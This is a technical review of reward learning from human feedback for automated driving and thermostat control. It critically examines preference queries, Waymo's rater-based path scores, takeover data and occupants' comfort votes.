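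Computing the best question took 79 seconds, too long for a person to wait each time. Bıyık and Sadigh reduced this to about five seconds per question by preparing ten at once. Their program started with 200 informative questions, then repeatedly found the two most similar and dropped the less informative one until ten were left.

They tested the algorithm first on simulated users with known weights, who answered the driving questions without errors. Success meant that the learned weights, $\hat w$, pointed in the same direction as the true ones, $w$:

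$$\text{alignment}=\frac{w\cdot\hat w}{\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\hat w\rVert}$$

An alignment of 1 means the learned weights match the true ones perfectly, but the alignment can be high even when the program makes a mistake that matters to passengers. Suppose the true weights are 0.6 for speed and 0.8 for avoiding collisions, and the program learns 0.8 for speed and 0.6 for avoiding collisions. The alignment is still 0.96, although the learned reward puts speed ahead of avoiding collisions.

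Real people have no known weights to compare the learned weights with, so Bıyık and Sadigh looked at the learned weights and the resulting driving, and judged that 70 questions were enough for safe and sensible behaviour. They don't report asking the ten participants whether they liked how the car drove.

Eight participants had similar preferences, but two tolerated some collisions. One preferred a collision to leaving the road. The other took some collisions for near misses, which seemed acceptable to them for the sake of speed. The researchers suggest that these two may prefer more aggressive driving. But the second person seems to have misjudged what happened, and the algorithm recorded the mistake as a preference.

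### Different feedback, different rewards

Suppose someone usually follows the car ahead at a distance of 1.2 seconds, claims to leave two seconds, and feels most comfortable as a passenger with 2.5. A reward learned from their driving would favour a gap of 1.2 seconds, one based on a questionnaire would favour two, and one learned from comparisons of rides would favour 2.5. Collecting more of the same feedback wouldn't resolve the disagreement. Recordings accurately show how the person drives, but the car needs to know how they want to be driven. Company datasets of driving style have the same limitation if they record only how people drive.

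Even judgements of a ride depend on the question asked. In the simulator study *Drivers' Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles*, participants found a defensive, human-like style the most comfortable, but people who seek excitement rated an aggressive style as more natural. *Drive My Way* (2026) had people watch short clips and judge whether the driving matched an instruction such as "conservative" or "aggressive". This tested whether they recognised the intended style, not whether they would want to ride in the car. In the simulator study by Haselberger and colleagues, people recognised the sporty style most reliably but liked it least.

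Ratings can also reflect things that people can't describe. Only 15 per cent of the participants in that study clearly noticed that the styles reacted differently to oncoming traffic, but oncoming lorries made participants less relaxed in every style except the passive one, which moved over the most. In *TRUCE-AV* (2025), most ratings of trust and comfort were near the favourable end of the scale. Asking people to compare two highly rated rides might still reveal a preference.

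Interventions can also be misleading because the correction may not be what the driver wants. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* describes a driver who pressed the accelerator four times while the car was slowing for two lower speed limits. The driver explained afterwards that they had wanted the car to slow down later and more smoothly. Copying the four bursts of acceleration would have made the ride jerkier.

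The paper's algorithm starts the correction up to three seconds earlier to allow for slow reactions. It then averages the corrected speed with the originally planned speed and smooths the result. If the planned speed was 80 kilometres per hour and the driver pushed it to 90, the car would drive at about 85 next time.

Forty-three regular users of driver assistance tried both versions in a moving simulator. With the learning version, their satisfaction with the car's speed rose from 3.06 to 4.14 out of 5, and the share of driving time with an active intervention fell from 55 to 23 per cent. All of them tried the learning version second and knew that the systems adapted to them in some way, so practice and expectations may account for part of the improvement. The learning version also learned from unintended interventions, which participants found hard to undo. It could also learn to exceed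 the speed limit, which the original system always kept to, so some of the satisfied drivers may have taught it to speed.

### Does context explain the inconsistency?

People's answers may look inconsistent because researchers compare answers about different situations. Someone may want a large gap on a motorway and a brisk turn in town. Being a passenger also differs from driving, because a passenger can't brake when something looks dangerous. If this explains the inconsistency, the reward model needs more information about the situation, and treating the answers as label noise would discard real preferences.

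Basu and colleagues found that the difference in defensiveness between the students' own driving style and the one they preferred varied with the task (F(3,58) = 4.13, p = .0101). Variation this large between tasks would arise about 1 per cent of the time if the task had no effect. But the test treats about 60 preferences as independent even though they came from 15 students, which can make the result look more certain than it is.

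The styles on offer could also have produced this effect. In the task with the slowing car, the "defensive" style scored −0.22, which is more aggressive than the average student's driving. In the other three tasks, it scored between 0.72 and 1.33. An average student who always preferred the defensive car would therefore appear to want driving more aggressive than their own in one task and more defensive than their own in the others.

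Other experiments give clearer evidence that context matters. In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025), people rated their comfort continuously during automated rides. A pedestrian made no difference to their lowest rating when the car drove calmly, but led to the most severe discomfort when it drove dynamically. Some participants said that seeing the car brake in good time during the calm ride had increased their trust. A reward that subtracts one fixed amount for dynamic driving and another for a pedestrian can't reproduce this pattern unless it also has a term for the combination.

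In the simulator study by Haselberger and colleagues, the driving situation changed people's ratings of the four driving styles but not the average ranking. Rain, for example, lowered the average relaxation rating for the sporty style from 0.50 to 0.06. The passive style always came first, followed by the lane-centred one, the replay and the sporty one, in both kinds of weather, with and without oncoming lorries, and on straights and curves. Individual participants may have changed their minds.

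Context also can't easily explain why people failed to recognise their own driving, since the replays used the same road or traffic conditions as the original drives. To find out how much of the remaining inconsistency is error, researchers would have to repeat some rides under identical conditions without telling the passengers. In both replay studies, participants experienced each style only once in each situation.

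## Driving company data: expert ratings and driver takeovers

Passengers can say which of two rides they preferred, but few have had to decide how a car should respond to a falling scooter or a flock of birds. Companies that operate automated cars have recordings of such events. They can get human feedback by paying trained raters to score possible paths through a recorded scene, or by collecting the moments when a driver took control from the car. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has published ratings, and researchers at the carmaker Li Auto have described how they use takeovers.

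### How Waymo's raters score a path

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents a Waymo dataset of 4,021 recordings, each 20 seconds long, of rare and difficult events. Programs searched the company's driving logs for scenes such as animals on the road, cyclists losing control and uniformed people directing traffic. People then rejected about 70 per cent of what the programs found. In a trial on 6.4 million miles of driving, about 0.03 per cent of the distance remained after both steps.

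In the recordings set aside for validation and testing, raters label a single moment each.

1. Raters watch the recording and pick the moment when the event is visible and the car has just begun to respond.
2. A motion-prediction program generates up to 64 paths that the car could take over the next five seconds. Software groups them by speed, acceleration and lane changes, and passes on a varied selection of usually fewer than 12.
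3. Raters pick three of these paths. At least one must be appropriate behaviour, and the other two should show different, possibly worse, ways of handling the scene.
4. Raters give each path a score from 0 to 10, starting at 10 and deducting points for faults.

| Fault | Deduction |
|---|---|
| Collision, near miss or other danger | 2 |
| Breaking a traffic law | 2 |
| Reacting too late | 2 |
| Unnecessary, sudden or overly cautious braking | 1 |
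| Hesitation, needless lane changes or other inefficiency | 1 |

The rater may deduct more if a path has several faults. The best path in every scene scored at least 6, which Xu and colleagues treat as the minimum for a safe and feasible path.

Fixed deductions probably make the ratings more uniform than simply asking raters for a number from 0 to 10. They also mean that raters judge only whether a fault, such as a near miss, occurred, while Waymo's rules set the deduction for it. In this respect the ratings resemble a hand-written reward that relies on a person instead of sensors to detect faults.

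The rules also have some odd consequences. A path with needless braking and some hesitation loses two points, the same as a path with one safety fault. Taken literally, the rules give a path whose only fault is a near miss a score of 8, well above the minimum for a safe path. Raters may well find a second fault in such a path, such as a late reaction, but the published rules don't require them to.

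Raters can also see more than a driver could, because their software lets them move forwards in time and compare each path with how everyone else on the road later moved. This helps them spot collisions, but hindsight can bias their ratings. For example, if a child at the kerb stays there throughout the recording, a rater might mark down a path by a point for braking too cautiously, even though slowing down was sensible when nobody knew what the child would do.

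### From three ratings to a score

A driving system will rarely plan exactly one of the three rated paths, so Waymo gives credit for being close to one. The Rater Feedback Score compares the planned position of the car with each rated path at two moments, 3 and 5 seconds ahead. Around the rated position lies a rectangle called the trust region. If the rated path starts at 11 metres per second (40 kilometres per hour) or faster, the rectangle has these margins:

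| | To each side | Ahead and behind |
|---|---|---|
| At 3 seconds | 1.0 m | 4.0 m |
| At 5 seconds | 1.8 m | 7.2 m |

Below 1.4 metres per second the margins are half as large, and between the two speeds they grow in a straight line.

A plan inside the rectangle earns the path's full rating, $s$. Outside it, the program divides the sideways error and the lengthwise error by their margins, takes the larger result, $m$, and awards

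$$s\times 0.1^{\,m-1}$$

A plan that is off by twice the margin therefore keeps a tenth of the rating. At each of the two moments, the program uses the highest result from any rated path. It then averages the two results and raises any average below 4 to 4.

Suppose a path is rated 10, and a fast-moving car's plan is 1.5 metres to the side of it after 3 seconds and 1.8 metres to the side after 5 seconds. The plan has no lengthwise error, and the other two rated paths are too far away to matter. At 3 seconds, $m$ is 1.5 and the result is 10 × 0.1^0.5, or 3.16. At 5 seconds, the plan is on the edge of the rectangle, so the result is 10. The score is (3.16 + 10) / 2 = 6.58. With the same errors at walking pace, the two results would be 0.1 and 1, and the program would raise their average of 0.55 to 4.

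To check the score, Xu and colleagues gave a simple driving system several advantages that should help in rare situations: training on such events, more cameras and a choice among several attempts. Its score rose step by step from 7.14 to 7.39. Across 19 systems from other teams, the score was only loosely related to the previous standard measure, the average distance between the plan and the recorded drive. These results suggest that the score responds to real improvements and measures something the average distance doesn't. Xu and colleagues don't report asking people whether they prefer the higher-scoring plans.

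### Where a good score can mislead

The floor of 4 gives very different plans the same score. In one of Waymo's examples, the system plans a right turn where every rated path turns left, and the plan scores 4. A sensible plan that resembles none of the three rated paths also scores 4. An average of 8 could therefore mean that every plan scores about 8, or that two thirds score 10 and one third score 4.

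The trust regions are also long enough that a plan ending in a crash can score 10. Suppose a car travelling at 11 metres per second brakes evenly and stops after 27.5 metres, three metres behind a stationary lorry, and the rater gives this path a 10. A plan that brakes about a quarter less hard is 2.5 metres further along after 3 seconds and 7 metres further along after 5. Both differences are within the margins, so the plan also scores 10, but the car would hit the lorry at about 16 kilometres per hour. Even if the rater had included the crashing path and marked it down, the plan would still score 10, because the program uses the most favourable of the three rated paths.

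The test is also open-loop: the system makes a plan but never drives. Everyone else on the road follows the recorded path whatever the car does. If the recorded car waited for a cyclist, the cyclist rides on even in versions where the car pulls out and a real cyclist would have braked. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, lists this lack of feedback among the reasons open-loop results differ from closed-loop ones, where the system drives and its earlier mistakes affect what happens next. Xu and colleagues acknowledge the limitation. They chose recordings because simulating realistic camera images would have taken too much computing power.

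Some open-loop scores do predict closed-loop driving. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared eight systems on two benchmarks. One benchmark, NAVSIM, scores plans on avoiding collisions, staying on the road and making progress. The systems' ranking on NAVSIM closely matched their ranking in simulated closed-loop driving, with a correlation of 0.90. Distance from the recorded path didn't reliably predict closed-loop driving. The comparison didn't include the Rater Feedback Score, which resembles both measures because it depends on distance from paths that people have checked for safety and progress.

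Xu and colleagues don't report inter-annotator agreement, which is the most serious gap in the evidence on how reliable the human feedback is. They also don't say how many people rated each scene. Raters could disagree in two ways, because they choose the three paths as well as scoring them. Two raters who would give any path the same score might still pick different sets, so a plan could score 10 with one set and 4 with the other. Waymo could measure the effect of such disagreement without much work by having a second rater repeat the whole procedure on a hundred scenes and recalculating each system's score.

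### Training on the score

In *Poutine*, Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025) used the ratings as a reward. Their system, also called Poutine, is a three-billion-parameter vision-language model. It first learned to predict paths, without ratings, from 83 hours of ordinary driving in Japan and 11 hours of Waymo's recordings. In the reinforcement learning stage, it generated eight paths for a scene, a program calculated the Rater Feedback Score of each, and training made the paths that scored above the group's average more likely. It needed no reward model because the score's formula already turns three ratings into a score for any path.

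This stage used only 1,437 human ratings, three for each of 479 scenes. Poutine's score on Waymo's test scenes rose from 7.91 to 7.99, the highest in the company's 2025 challenge. In a separate test, the team trained on 416 of the scenes and found a clear improvement on the other 63, so the model hadn't simply memorised the rated paths.

Most of Poutine's performance came from the recordings, not the ratings. It scored 7.91 before training on the ratings, while AutoVLA, a similar system, scored 7.556 after training with a reward for staying close to the recorded path. Xu and colleagues credit Poutine's reward for much of its final 0.43-point lead over AutoVLA, but the choice of reward can explain at most about 0.08 points of it, because that is all Poutine gained from reinforcement learning, which helped AutoVLA too.

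The recorded driving scores only 8.13 on the validation scenes, and Poutine reached 8.12 without using ratings. Either the recorded car handled many of these scenes imperfectly, or its path was too far from the ones the raters chose. We therefore can't tell from a higher score whether a system would drive better than the recorded car.

Later systems have raised the test score slowly. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) reports the best published result as of late 2026, 8.135. It starts with Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model that generates written reasoning before it plans a path, and uses 120 rated scenes to train small networks that set how strongly the reasoning influences the path. *GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reached 8.110 without reinforcement learning. It proposes 64 paths, and a network trained on the rater score selects one. *NORD* (Rawal, Gupta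 and colleagues, 2026) used the score as a reward in about 450 scenes, much as Poutine did, but its model had been trained on only 12,000 driving samples and no written reasoning. It scored 7.709, which again suggests that a few hundred ratings can refine a driving system but can't replace training on large amounts of driving data.

The top scores are now close together. Seo and Joa beat the previous best published score by 0.056. If the scores of single scenes had a standard deviation of 2 points, an average over the 1,505 test scenes would have a standard error of about 0.05. Comparing two systems on the same scenes is more precise than that, but the published tables of test scores include no margins of error. The overall score is the mean of eleven category scores, so a scene in a small category counts for more than a scene in a large one.

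None of these results shows that training on ratings makes a car drive better in traffic that reacts to it. In Seo and Joa's closed-loop test, their method completed 262 of 300 simulated scenes without an at-fault collision or leaving the road, compared with 252 for the original model. But the networks in that test had learned from distances to recorded drives, not from ratings. GGDriver's closed-loop result comes from a different benchmark, which has no ratings.

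### Takeovers as a way to find scenes

*Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes TrajHF, a method for adapting a car's driving style. Researchers at Li Auto and their university colleagues tried it with an aggressive style. They first had to find useful examples, because most driving, such as following another car at a steady speed, reveals no particular style. Style shows when the driver has a real choice, such as whether to cross into the oncoming lane to overtake.

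Labeling the recordings by hand proved inefficient, so the team turned to driver takeovers. They sorted the takeovers into six classes, including "too aggressive" and "too conservative". A "too conservative" takeover suggests that the scene allowed a bolder path and that the driver wanted one. The team could use these classes to write rules or train models to find similar scenes in a much larger collection. Other rules locate the key frames, in which the car begins to change speed or direction, and people check a random sample.

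Using takeovers this way largely avoids having to work out which earlier action caused an intervention, because the takeover only has to identify a type of scene. This approach still depends on interpreting the driver's reasons correctly. A driver who speeds up may think the car is driving too cautiously, or may be about to miss an exit. The paper doesn't report who or what sorted the takeovers, or how often the sorting was right.

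The resulting collection contains 4,489 clips of aggressive driving, each with the path that the human driver took. For every clip, the model proposes eight paths, and each one earns a reward for closeness to the driver's:

$$R=-\left(0.5\,D_{\text{average}}+0.5\,D_{\text{end}}\right)$$

The first term measures the distance between the two paths over the whole four seconds, and the second measures the distance between their end points. As in Poutine, training then favours the paths that score above the group's average. A further loss limits how far the model moves from what it had learned before.

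The method uses human feedback in the choice of scenes and in the recorded drives. Despite the paper's title, nobody compares paths during training, and the system learns no reward from people's judgements, so the method is closer to imitation learning than to preference-based reinforcement learning.

Distance is also a poor measure of style. Suppose a driver overtakes a cyclist and is 30 metres down the road after four seconds. One plan also overtakes but reaches 40 metres, while another stays behind the cyclist and reaches 22 metres. The plan that stays behind ends 8 metres from the driver's position and the one that overtakes ends 10 metres away, so the plan that stays behind gets a higher reward for its end point. Li and colleagues make the same argument when they explain why they didn't rely on distances to evaluate the finished model, but they don't discuss what it means for a reward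 built from distances.

### What "better or equal" means

Five professional annotators compared paths from the tuned model with paths from the original, without knowing which was which. They could choose either path or say that both fitted the aggressive style equally well. They rated the tuned model better or equal in 75 per cent of cases, compared with 65 per cent for a model that had learned from the same clips by ordinary supervised training.

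A tie counts in favour of both models, so the tuned model's 75 per cent includes any ties as well as the cases where the annotators preferred it. They preferred the original in the remaining 25 per cent. The paper doesn't give the number of ties, so the share of cases where they preferred the tuned model is unknown.

| Ties | Tuned model preferred | Original model preferred |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 25% |
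| 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 60% | 15% | 25% |

If half the comparisons were ties, the models would be equally good, and each would be rated better or equal in 75 per cent of comparisons. The supervised model would be as good as the original if about 31 per cent were ties. The original model won outright less often against the reinforcement learning version than against the supervised one, but neither figure comes from a direct comparison of the two tuned models.

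The choice of clips makes the result even harder to interpret. Li and colleagues hand-picked 199 of the 317 test clips because the original model's driving in them clearly departed from the desired style. Selecting clips this way gives any other model an advantage. For example, if two equally good models each fail on 40 per cent of clips, independently of each other, the second will succeed on 60 per cent of the clips where the first fails and fail on the rest. If the annotators call every shared failure a tie, the second model's better-or-equal rate on these clips is 100 per cent, although it is no better overall.

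The annotators still preferred the original model in a quarter of cases, which is surprising given this head start. The tuned model may have done even worse in those scenes, or the annotators may have had different ideas of what aggressive driving looks like. Inter-annotator agreement would help separate these explanations, but the paper reports only an average over the five annotators. It acknowledges that human annotations can be subjective and inconsistent.

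As in *Drive My Way*, the annotators judged only whether the driving matched a named style. In one of the TrajHF paper's examples, the original model stays behind pedestrians or cyclists while another vehicle approaches, and the tuned model uses the oncoming lane to pass them. An annotator who considers this reckless should still choose it as the more aggressive path. Passengers may want different driving from what the annotators chose, particularly as many people misjudge their own driving style.

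The paper presents a high score on the NAVSIM benchmark as evidence that the method respects safety constraints. But the team trained the model for that benchmark without Li Auto's ordinary driving data, and the paper doesn't mention tuning it on the aggressive clips. The score therefore seems to reflect the underlying design rather than the model that learned to drive aggressively. The aggressive model's proposals also became less varied. Their average distance from the drivers' paths fell from 1.49 to 1.12 metres, but the best proposal for each scene was slightly further away than before.

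### Takeovers by a program

*TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses takeovers directly as preference labels, much as OHP-RL uses an operator's corrections, but the "expert" who takes over is a program. Because academic researchers lack public data on real takeovers, *TakeAD* uses PDM-Lite, a set of hand-written driving rules, in the CARLA simulator. PDM-Lite reads the exact positions and speeds of all road users from the simulator, so it doesn't need cameras.

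The program runs in the background while the learned policy drives. It takes over for exactly two seconds if it predicts a collision or if its steering command differs from the policy's by more than a set amount. People or an automatic check of the simulator's records remove the few takeovers in which the program itself crashed, left the route or got stuck.

The policy first learns to imitate the program's driving during takeovers. Each recorded situation then supplies a pair of actions, with the program's action preferred and the policy's most likely action rejected. Training raises the probability of the preferred action relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model. The updated policy then drives again and triggers new takeovers. Five rounds produced about 33,000 samples.

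In closed-loop tests on 220 routes, the driving score rose from 61.8 to 71.4 out of 100, and the share of routes that the car completed on time and without violations rose from 25 to 41 per cent. In a comparison of training strategies, imitation alone raised the score to 63.6, preferences alone to 63.4 and the two together to 65.9.

Unlike the rater-score experiments, this is evidence that takeover data can improve driving when other traffic reacts to the car. But PDM-Lite's takeovers are much cleaner than a person's. The program doesn't get distracted or take over because it is in a hurry, and it can detect hazards a driver couldn't see. It also reacts to a difference in steering commands before any mistake is visible, while a driver has to notice a problem from the car's movement. Every takeover follows a known rule, so nobody has to guess the reason for it.

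TrajHF uses human takeovers without treating them as preferences, while the takeovers that TakeAD treats as preferences don't come from people. Combining the two approaches would mean training on real drivers' actions, including late and mistaken ones, and testing the result in closed-loop driving.

### Two partial checks on label quality

Without agreement figures from Waymo or Li Auto, the closest measurements come from studies with other purposes. For *DriveDNA*, Wang, Li and Zhou (2026) collected 975 hours of everyday driving from volunteers with a recording device behind the windscreen. Programs label one-minute stretches with behaviours such as hard braking or a large headway (the time gap to the vehicle in front). A stretch gets a "high" label if its measurement is in the top fifth for similar traffic situations, and a "low" label if in the bottom fifth.

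In an audit of 240 such labels, a person watched the video next to graphs of the car's movements and judged whether each label fitted. The person agreed with 93 per cent of the labels. Agreement was lowest for large headway, at 84 per cent, and highest for slowing before a curve, at 100 per cent. Wang and colleagues describe headway as the most subjective of the judgements, which makes sense because nothing in the video marks the point at which the gap to the car ahead becomes large.

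These percentages exclude cases where the auditor was unsure. For large headway, the auditor accepted 21 labels, rejected 4 and couldn't decide on 5. Counting the undecided cases lowers the share of accepted labels from 84 to 70 per cent for large headway, and from 93 to 88 per cent overall. The large-headway sample is also small, so 21 out of 25 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 65 to 94 per cent.

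The audit also probably gives higher figures than a test of inter-annotator agreement would, because the auditor was checking existing labels with the measurements in view and may have accepted borderline ones they wouldn't have chosen unprompted. A label can also be correct without indicating whether the driving was good. If people find it hard to agree on whether a gap is large, they may find it harder to agree on whether it is too large, which is closer to what a "too conservative" takeover implies.

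A second audit is more directly relevant to TrajHF, which also finds scenes automatically. Five annotators watched video clips of manoeuvres that a program had detected. They confirmed 99.6 per cent of the decelerations and 94.8 per cent of the turns at intersections, but only 61.2 per cent of the lane changes. On several Ford models, faulty tracking of the lane markings made the car appear to drift sideways. Overtaking and changing lanes are central to what TrajHF treats as aggressive driving, so random checks of its scenes could miss a weakness confined to those manoeuvres unless the team counted errors separately for each type. Wang and colleagues had people review all 36,488 possible lane changes that had viewable video.

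Ding, Veer and colleagues (2025), at NVIDIA and two universities, collected human comparisons of traffic scenes in *Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios*. Five annotators each chose the more interactive scene in 1,000 pairs, meaning the one in which road users affect each other more. They did not judge the quality of driving. The researchers trained a separate reward model on each annotator's answers and another on all the answers together. They then tested formulas for detecting interaction against the pooled model's ranking of scenes. The best formula had a correlation of more than 0.82 with that ranking, while simple rules such as counting nearby vehicles stayed below 0.3.

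Ding and colleagues checked the labels by training the reward models on growing shares of the data. The results levelled off at about 70 per cent of a single person's answers (700 pairs) and about 30 per cent of the pooled answers (1,500 pairs). Ding and colleagues conclude that they had collected enough labels.

Having enough labels to train a reward model doesn't mean that the annotators agree. An annotator who always picked the scene with more vehicles would be very easy to predict, so that person's reward model would stop improving after relatively few labels, even if the other four annotators used a different criterion. The pooled model would then learn a compromise between the criteria. The paper gives no direct rate of agreement between the annotators, but their five separate reward models could be used to rank the same scenes. Similar rankings would suggest that the annotators shared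 a standard, and different ones would show in which kinds of traffic they disagreed.

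## Energy studies with occupants: overrides and comfort reports

People can compare two videos of a robot arm or a car, but they have to be in a room to judge its temperature. Researchers who train heating and cooling controllers therefore use feedback that occupants give as they go about their day. Occupants may override the thermostat or, when asked, vote for "warmer", "cooler" or "no change". Some studies also use wearable sensors to record physiological signals, such as skin temperature and heart rate.

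The reward uses each kind of feedback differently. An override counts as a penalty. Researchers can use votes to train a model that predicts comfort, then reward the controller for predicted comfort. Physiological signals don't express a preference by themselves, so researchers use them as inputs to such a model. A controller rewarded only for avoiding complaints could run up the energy bill, so the reward also subtracts the cost of energy, and the designer sets the weight of each part.

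### A simulated household with a thermostat

Liang, Say and colleagues (2025), in *Human-in-the-Loop AI for HVAC Management Enhancing Comfort and Energy Efficiency*, trained a controller on overrides of a home's heating and cooling. The overrides came from a formula, not from people. The occupancy data was recorded in a real household, and the weather and electricity prices came from Melbourne in May 2023. They trained the controller on 23 days of this data and tested it on the other seven.

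The simulation repeats four steps every 15 minutes.

1. The policy turns the system on or off. Its inputs include the indoor and outdoor temperatures, the electricity price, forecasts of weather and price, and a list of the overrides from the past four hours.
2. If someone is at home and the policy's choice wouldn't bring the room closer to 22 °C, the program draws at random whether the occupant overrides it.
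3. An override takes effect immediately and goes on the list.
4. The program calculates the reward from the overrides and the energy used.

For a room temperature of $T$, the chance of an override in step 2 is

$$p=\min\left(\left(\frac{T-22}{3}\right)^2,\;p_{\max}\right)$$

With $p_{\max}$ at 1, the chance of an override is 11 per cent at 21 °C, 44 per cent at 20 °C and 100 per cent at 19 °C.

The penalty for an override depends on how recently the occupant last intervened. It is 1.65 points if the previous override came 15 minutes earlier, 1.07 points if it came two hours earlier and zero if it came four hours earlier. The program adds up the penalties for all the overrides on the list. As written, the formula gives no penalty for an isolated override, apart from the loss of a small bonus that the controller earns whenever someone is at home and doesn't intervene.

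The total reward is

$$r=-\left[\beta\,C_{\text{discomfort}}+(1-\beta)\,C_{\text{energy}}\right]$$

where β is the weight on comfort. As with the weights in the battery experiment, the meaning of β depends on the units. The system uses 0.875 kWh in 15 minutes, which costs about 0.09 dollars at a price of 0.10 dollars per kWh. At equal weights, a second override 15 minutes after the first then costs as much as nearly five hours of heating. If the program used the same price in dollars per megawatt-hour, that override would cost less than a minute of heating.

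This system's policy learns during training which conditions lead to penalties. Afterwards, its only information about the occupant's comfort is the list of recent overrides, and no part of the system estimates the occupant's preferred temperature. Every simulated occupant wanted 22 °C in both training and the test, so the experiment doesn't show whether the controller would adapt to someone who prefers 20 °C.

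### What the occupancy data added

Liang's team compared four versions of the controller. One received perfect two-hour forecasts of whether anyone would be at home, one received realistic forecasts that were 92.5 per cent accurate, one received only the current occupancy, and one received no occupancy data. The overrides still give the last version some information about occupancy, because they only happen when someone is at home.

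Perfect forecasts gave the best results at every comfort weight. Realistic forecasts were no better than current occupancy alone at weights of up to 0.5, but they helped at higher weights. Costs were higher without occupancy data, although Liang and colleagues describe the number of overrides as reasonable. They show energy costs and overrides only in graphs and don't state a percentage saved, but they do give numbers for temperature.

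| Controller | Occupied time outside 19–25 °C | Average distance from 22 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from overrides | 10.24% | 1.82 °C |
| Simple rule: on when someone is home | 3.13% | 0.49 °C |
| Optimiser with perfect forecasts | 0% | 1.60 °C |

By both measures, the simple rule kept the room more comfortable than the learned controller did, although the abstract claims lower costs while "maintaining or enhancing occupant comfort". The comparison puts the learned controller at a slight disadvantage, because its figures are averages over all four versions and all comfort weights, including those that favour saving money. The optimiser also let the temperature drift, but it was given the comfort limits and always stayed within them.

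### When nobody touches the thermostat

The controller's small bonus for not being overridden treats a lack of overrides as comfort. Liang's team tested the effect of less frequent responses by lowering the maximum chance of an override from 100 to 50 per cent after training. The total cost fell slightly because fewer overrides meant fewer penalties, even though the room was no more comfortable. The average distance from 22 °C hardly changed in the version with perfect forecasts and varied by up to about 12 per cent in the version without occupancy data.

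Real overrides are rare. *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* (Kane and Sharma, 2019) analysed records from about 27,000 homes with smart thermostats, focusing on 1,410 homes with one occupant. On average, people changed the setting by hand 0.9 times a day. Roughly 95 of the day's 96 quarter-hours therefore pass without an override, during which people may be comfortable, asleep, out or wearing a jumper. The analysis also left out homes with fewer than ten manual changes, so it provides little evidence about people who put up with discomfort.

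Sensors don't fully solve this problem. Kane and Sharma cite a detection rate of only 33 per cent for motion sensors when someone is present. A sensor can miss a person reading on the sofa, and a controller that saves energy in empty houses would then let the room get cold.

They also describe a Massachusetts trial in which a utility changed customers' thermostat settings to reduce peak demand. Up to 30 per cent of participants overrode the change or opted out when it lasted eight hours, compared with 10 per cent when it lasted three. The rest did nothing during the longer events, but we can't tell how many of them were comfortable.

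Overrides can be misleading too. More than half of the manual changes in the thermostat data replaced a setting that the same user had chosen earlier, so they weren't complaints about the automation. About 20 per cent of users made several changes in a row. Kane and Sharma suggest that some of them think a higher setting heats the room faster, as opening a radiator valve further would. The reward in the simulated household penalises repeated overrides most heavily, so it could penalise a controller for a user's misunderstanding of the thermostat. People may also turn the heating up because they expect the utility to turn it down soon, and such an override reflects their plans more than their current comfort.

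Simulations could at least imitate these habits better. *CityLearn v2* (2024), a simulator for groups of buildings, can estimate the chance and size of an override from local thermostat records, with separate models for each season and type of occupant.

### Half an hour late

In the thermostat data, people who changed the setting by 2 °F (1.1 °C) did so after about 30 minutes on average, and those who changed it by 8 °F (4.4 °C) did so after about 15. This delay includes both the time the room takes to change temperature and the time the occupant takes to notice and act. A controller that decides every 15 minutes would have made one or two more decisions by then. If it attributes the override to its latest decision, it may penalise one that had begun to correct the problem. In the simulation by Liang's team, occupants react within the same 15-minute interval, and the team leaves delayed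 feedback to future work.

*Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) addresses the part of the delay caused by the building. Walls and water pipes store heat, so the effect of a decision may appear only several steps later. The program first predicts how conditions in the room would change if the current settings stayed the same, then compares each possible change in settings with that prediction. In simulations, it used 11.2 per cent less energy than the best competing methods and reduced discomfort by 44.2 per cent. But the discomfort figure comes from an engineering standard rather than occupants' votes, and the method doesn't model how long people take to respond.

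### Asking for votes instead

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by asking occupants directly. In *Learning Personalized Thermal Preferences via Bayesian Active Learning with Unimodality Constraints*, Awalgaonkar, Bilionis and colleagues (2019) did this with six people in private offices in Indiana. The researchers decided against pairwise comparisons because changing the room temperature took about half an hour, and pilot tests suggested that people would forget how the first temperature had felt.

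Participants therefore judged one temperature at a time. After 30 minutes at a given temperature, each participant answered "prefer warmer", "prefer cooler" or "satisfied". The program treats each answer as information about the slope of a curve of comfort against temperature. At that temperature, the curve rises if the answer is "prefer warmer", falls if it is "prefer cooler" and is flat if it is "satisfied". The program assumes that the curve has a single peak, so someone who wants a warmer room at 21 °C should also want one at 20 °C. It then picks the next temperature based on the expected improvement over the best one so far.

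This is a form of query selection that saves a lot of time. According to Awalgaonkar and colleagues, an earlier method needed more than 90 votes from a person before the results settled. Their method stopped after five to ten questions, although ten questions still take at least five hours.

| Participant | Questions | Estimated best temperature | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 24.0 °C | 23.4–24.7 °C |
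| 2 | 6 | 22.5 °C | 21.9–23.1 °C |
| 3 | 7 | 23.1 °C | 22.0–24.0 °C |
| 4 | 8 | 23.3 °C | 22.6–24.0 °C |
| 5 | 10 | 22.3 °C | 20.2–23.4 °C |
| 6 | 10 | 25.0 °C | 22.8–26.8 °C |

Participants 5 and 6 had no clear favourite temperature and were content over a range of several degrees. Any single best temperature estimated for them is mostly a result of assuming that preference has one peak, and a controller could save energy by using the whole range.

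The published votes also allow a small test of whether people answer consistently. In ten cases, a participant judged the same temperature two or three times, and in nine of them all the answers agreed. In the tenth, participant 3 was satisfied at 23.5 °C the first time and wanted a cooler room the second. These results can't establish how consistent people are in general, because the first answer was "satisfied" in all ten cases. The program mostly returned to temperatures that people already liked, and it never checked whether someone who had asked for a warmer room would ask again at the same temperature.

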